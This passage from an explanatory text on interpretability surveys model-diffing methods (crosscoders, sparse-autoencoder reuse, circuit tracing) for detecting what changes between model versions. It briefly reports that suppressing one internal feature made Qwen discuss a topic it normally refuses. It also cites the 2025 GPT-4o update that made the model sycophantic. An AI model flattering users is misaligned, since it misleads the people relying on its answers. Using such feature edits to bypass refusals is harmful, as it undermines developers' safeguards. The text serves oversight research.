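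Second, the crosscoder can list one concept twice. At an activation of 1, a shared feature with vectors of length 2 and 3 incurs a penalty of 5λ. Two separate features, one for each model, incur 2λ + 3λ, which is also 5λ. The crosscoder can therefore record a shared concept as one lost feature and one new one without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

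To detect both errors, they take the chat vector of a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. Multiples of 0.9 and 1 mean the feature is almost equally present in both models, while 0.05 and 1 mean it is probably specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features that looked new in the crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed a version of this test.

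To fix this, they replace the penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Most of the features that looked new with BatchTopK passed the test. One was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user or to different kinds of harmful request.

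Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter. They added the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 features, the half with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the older penalty, Δ did not identify the features that mattered.

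All the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct had at least as much effect, so a list of new features may omit much of what changed. The method also cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now activates in new situations.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that training favours shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features specific to one model tended to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

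### Comparing models with different designs

For a newly trained model, researchers need a method that works when the two models share no weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some of the crosscoder's features for each model and prevent those features from contributing to the other model. In a test with 2,048 artificial concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this method found more of those 102 but generally produced more false alarms.

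Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. They also found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The Llama feature can therefore produce such answers, but there is no evidence that the model normally relies on it.

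Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Qwen feature appeared in all five runs of the method and the Llama feature in four. It also reports that one comparison can flag thousands of features, only a few of which may matter. The researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve, so the number flagged does not measure how different the models are.

### Reusing old features in the new version

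Reusing the old version's features on the new one would take less work. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tried this with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that already followed instructions. Chopra fine-tuned copies of it on different tasks and applied the original sparse autoencoders to each.

In a small single-author preprint, Chopra reports that after the model was trained on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, its layer 22 activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the similarity of the feature activations had fallen to 0.56. In layer 7, the similarity of the feature activations was 0.87. The two layer 22 figures are compatible because vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by √(2 × 0.04), or 28% of their length, which is enough to push many features above or below their thresholds. A lower similarity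 does not show that any particular explanation failed.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports more favourable results for Dream-7B, which generates text by a different process called diffusion. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model also worked well on the instruction-tuned version, except in the deepest of the six layers tested. Both studies suggest that old features are least reliable near the output.

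Features can also survive *pruning*, which removes weights to make a model cheaper to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that Google's sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations unexplained. Removing half of the weights raised this to 2.4% with one pruning method and 7.7% with another. For Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share was already 27% before pruning.

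Features can reconstruct the new model's activations well even if their labels no longer apply. A feature labelled "Texas" could still help reconstruct them while responding to a wider range of text than before or having a different effect on the output. To check the labels, someone has to read new examples and repeat the interventions.

If the old features do not fit the updated model, they may still be a useful starting point. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) converted a small model's sparse autoencoder for use in a larger model. Starting from the converted version could halve the compute needed to train the larger model's autoencoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates several models' activations into one common space with 32,768 features. It trains these features on four model families and then uses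 them on a fifth, OLMo, without retraining. For 590 candidate features, the texts that most activated a feature in one model and those that most activated it in another typically had an overlap of 0.57. A label written for one model is therefore only a reasonable first guess for another.

### A service that changes under the same name

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version became *sycophantic*, agreeing with users too readily. A service can thus change its behaviour noticeably while keeping its name. Anthropic suggests that comparing the features of the two versions might have revealed the problem before release. Nobody has tested this, and Jiralerspong and Bricken studied only open models.

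Developers may not need features to notice such a change. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model describes the differences between two models. The two methods performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more general. *Diff Mining* identifies the tokens that are most often among those whose logits change most between versions. This can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text, before the difference is obvious in the answers.

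These methods find a change without explaining it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that separate explanations of the two versions don't explain it either. Suppose a trace of the old GPT-4o showed why it criticised a bad business plan, and a trace of the new one showed why it praised the plan. We still wouldn't know which of the many differences between the traces turned criticism into praise. Copying activations from one version to the other, as Prakash and colleagues did, tests this directly.

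Outsiders can do little of this with a closed model. They can send the same prompts to the old and new versions, if the company keeps both available, and compare the answers. Without the weights, they cannot apply a crosscoder, repeat an ablation or find out whether the company fine-tuned the old model or trained a new one. Results from open models can suggest hypotheses about a commercial service, but only the company can test them.

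### Explaining every version afresh

If automated tools could trace each new version quickly, it might not matter whether old explanations survive. The computation is probably affordable for a large company. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a transcoder for a 9-billion-weight model would take 3,800 processor hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $9,500 per update, though the largest commercial models would cost far more. Arora and colleagues avoid this cost by tracing neurons instead. Their scores need one backward calculation through the model, compared with ten for the older method they tested.

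People's time is harder to save. In both studies, researchers still did some of the choosing or grouping by hand, and someone would have to recheck the automatically written labels for each version of the model.

The bigger problem is that tracing often fails. It worked on about a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it worked equally often for each version, we could compare explanations of both versions for at most about one prompt in four, or about one in sixteen if success on the two versions were independent.

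Two traces can also differ when the model has not changed. Li and Subramani's two scoring methods produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23. A similar overlap between circuits from an old version and a new one might therefore have nothing to do with the update. Researchers should use the same method and prompts for both versions, and trace the old version more than once to see how much its circuits vary. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check when they altered some of their prompts and measured how many of a circuit's edges remained.

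After fine-tuning, it is usually better to begin by repeating the old experiment. With only 500 prompts per model and no new search, Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B's circuit still worked in Vicuna. In Goat, faithfulness dropped to 0.89, so they knew that something was missing, and a new search found the extra heads. Researchers cannot begin this way with a newly trained model, because they first have to find the corresponding components.
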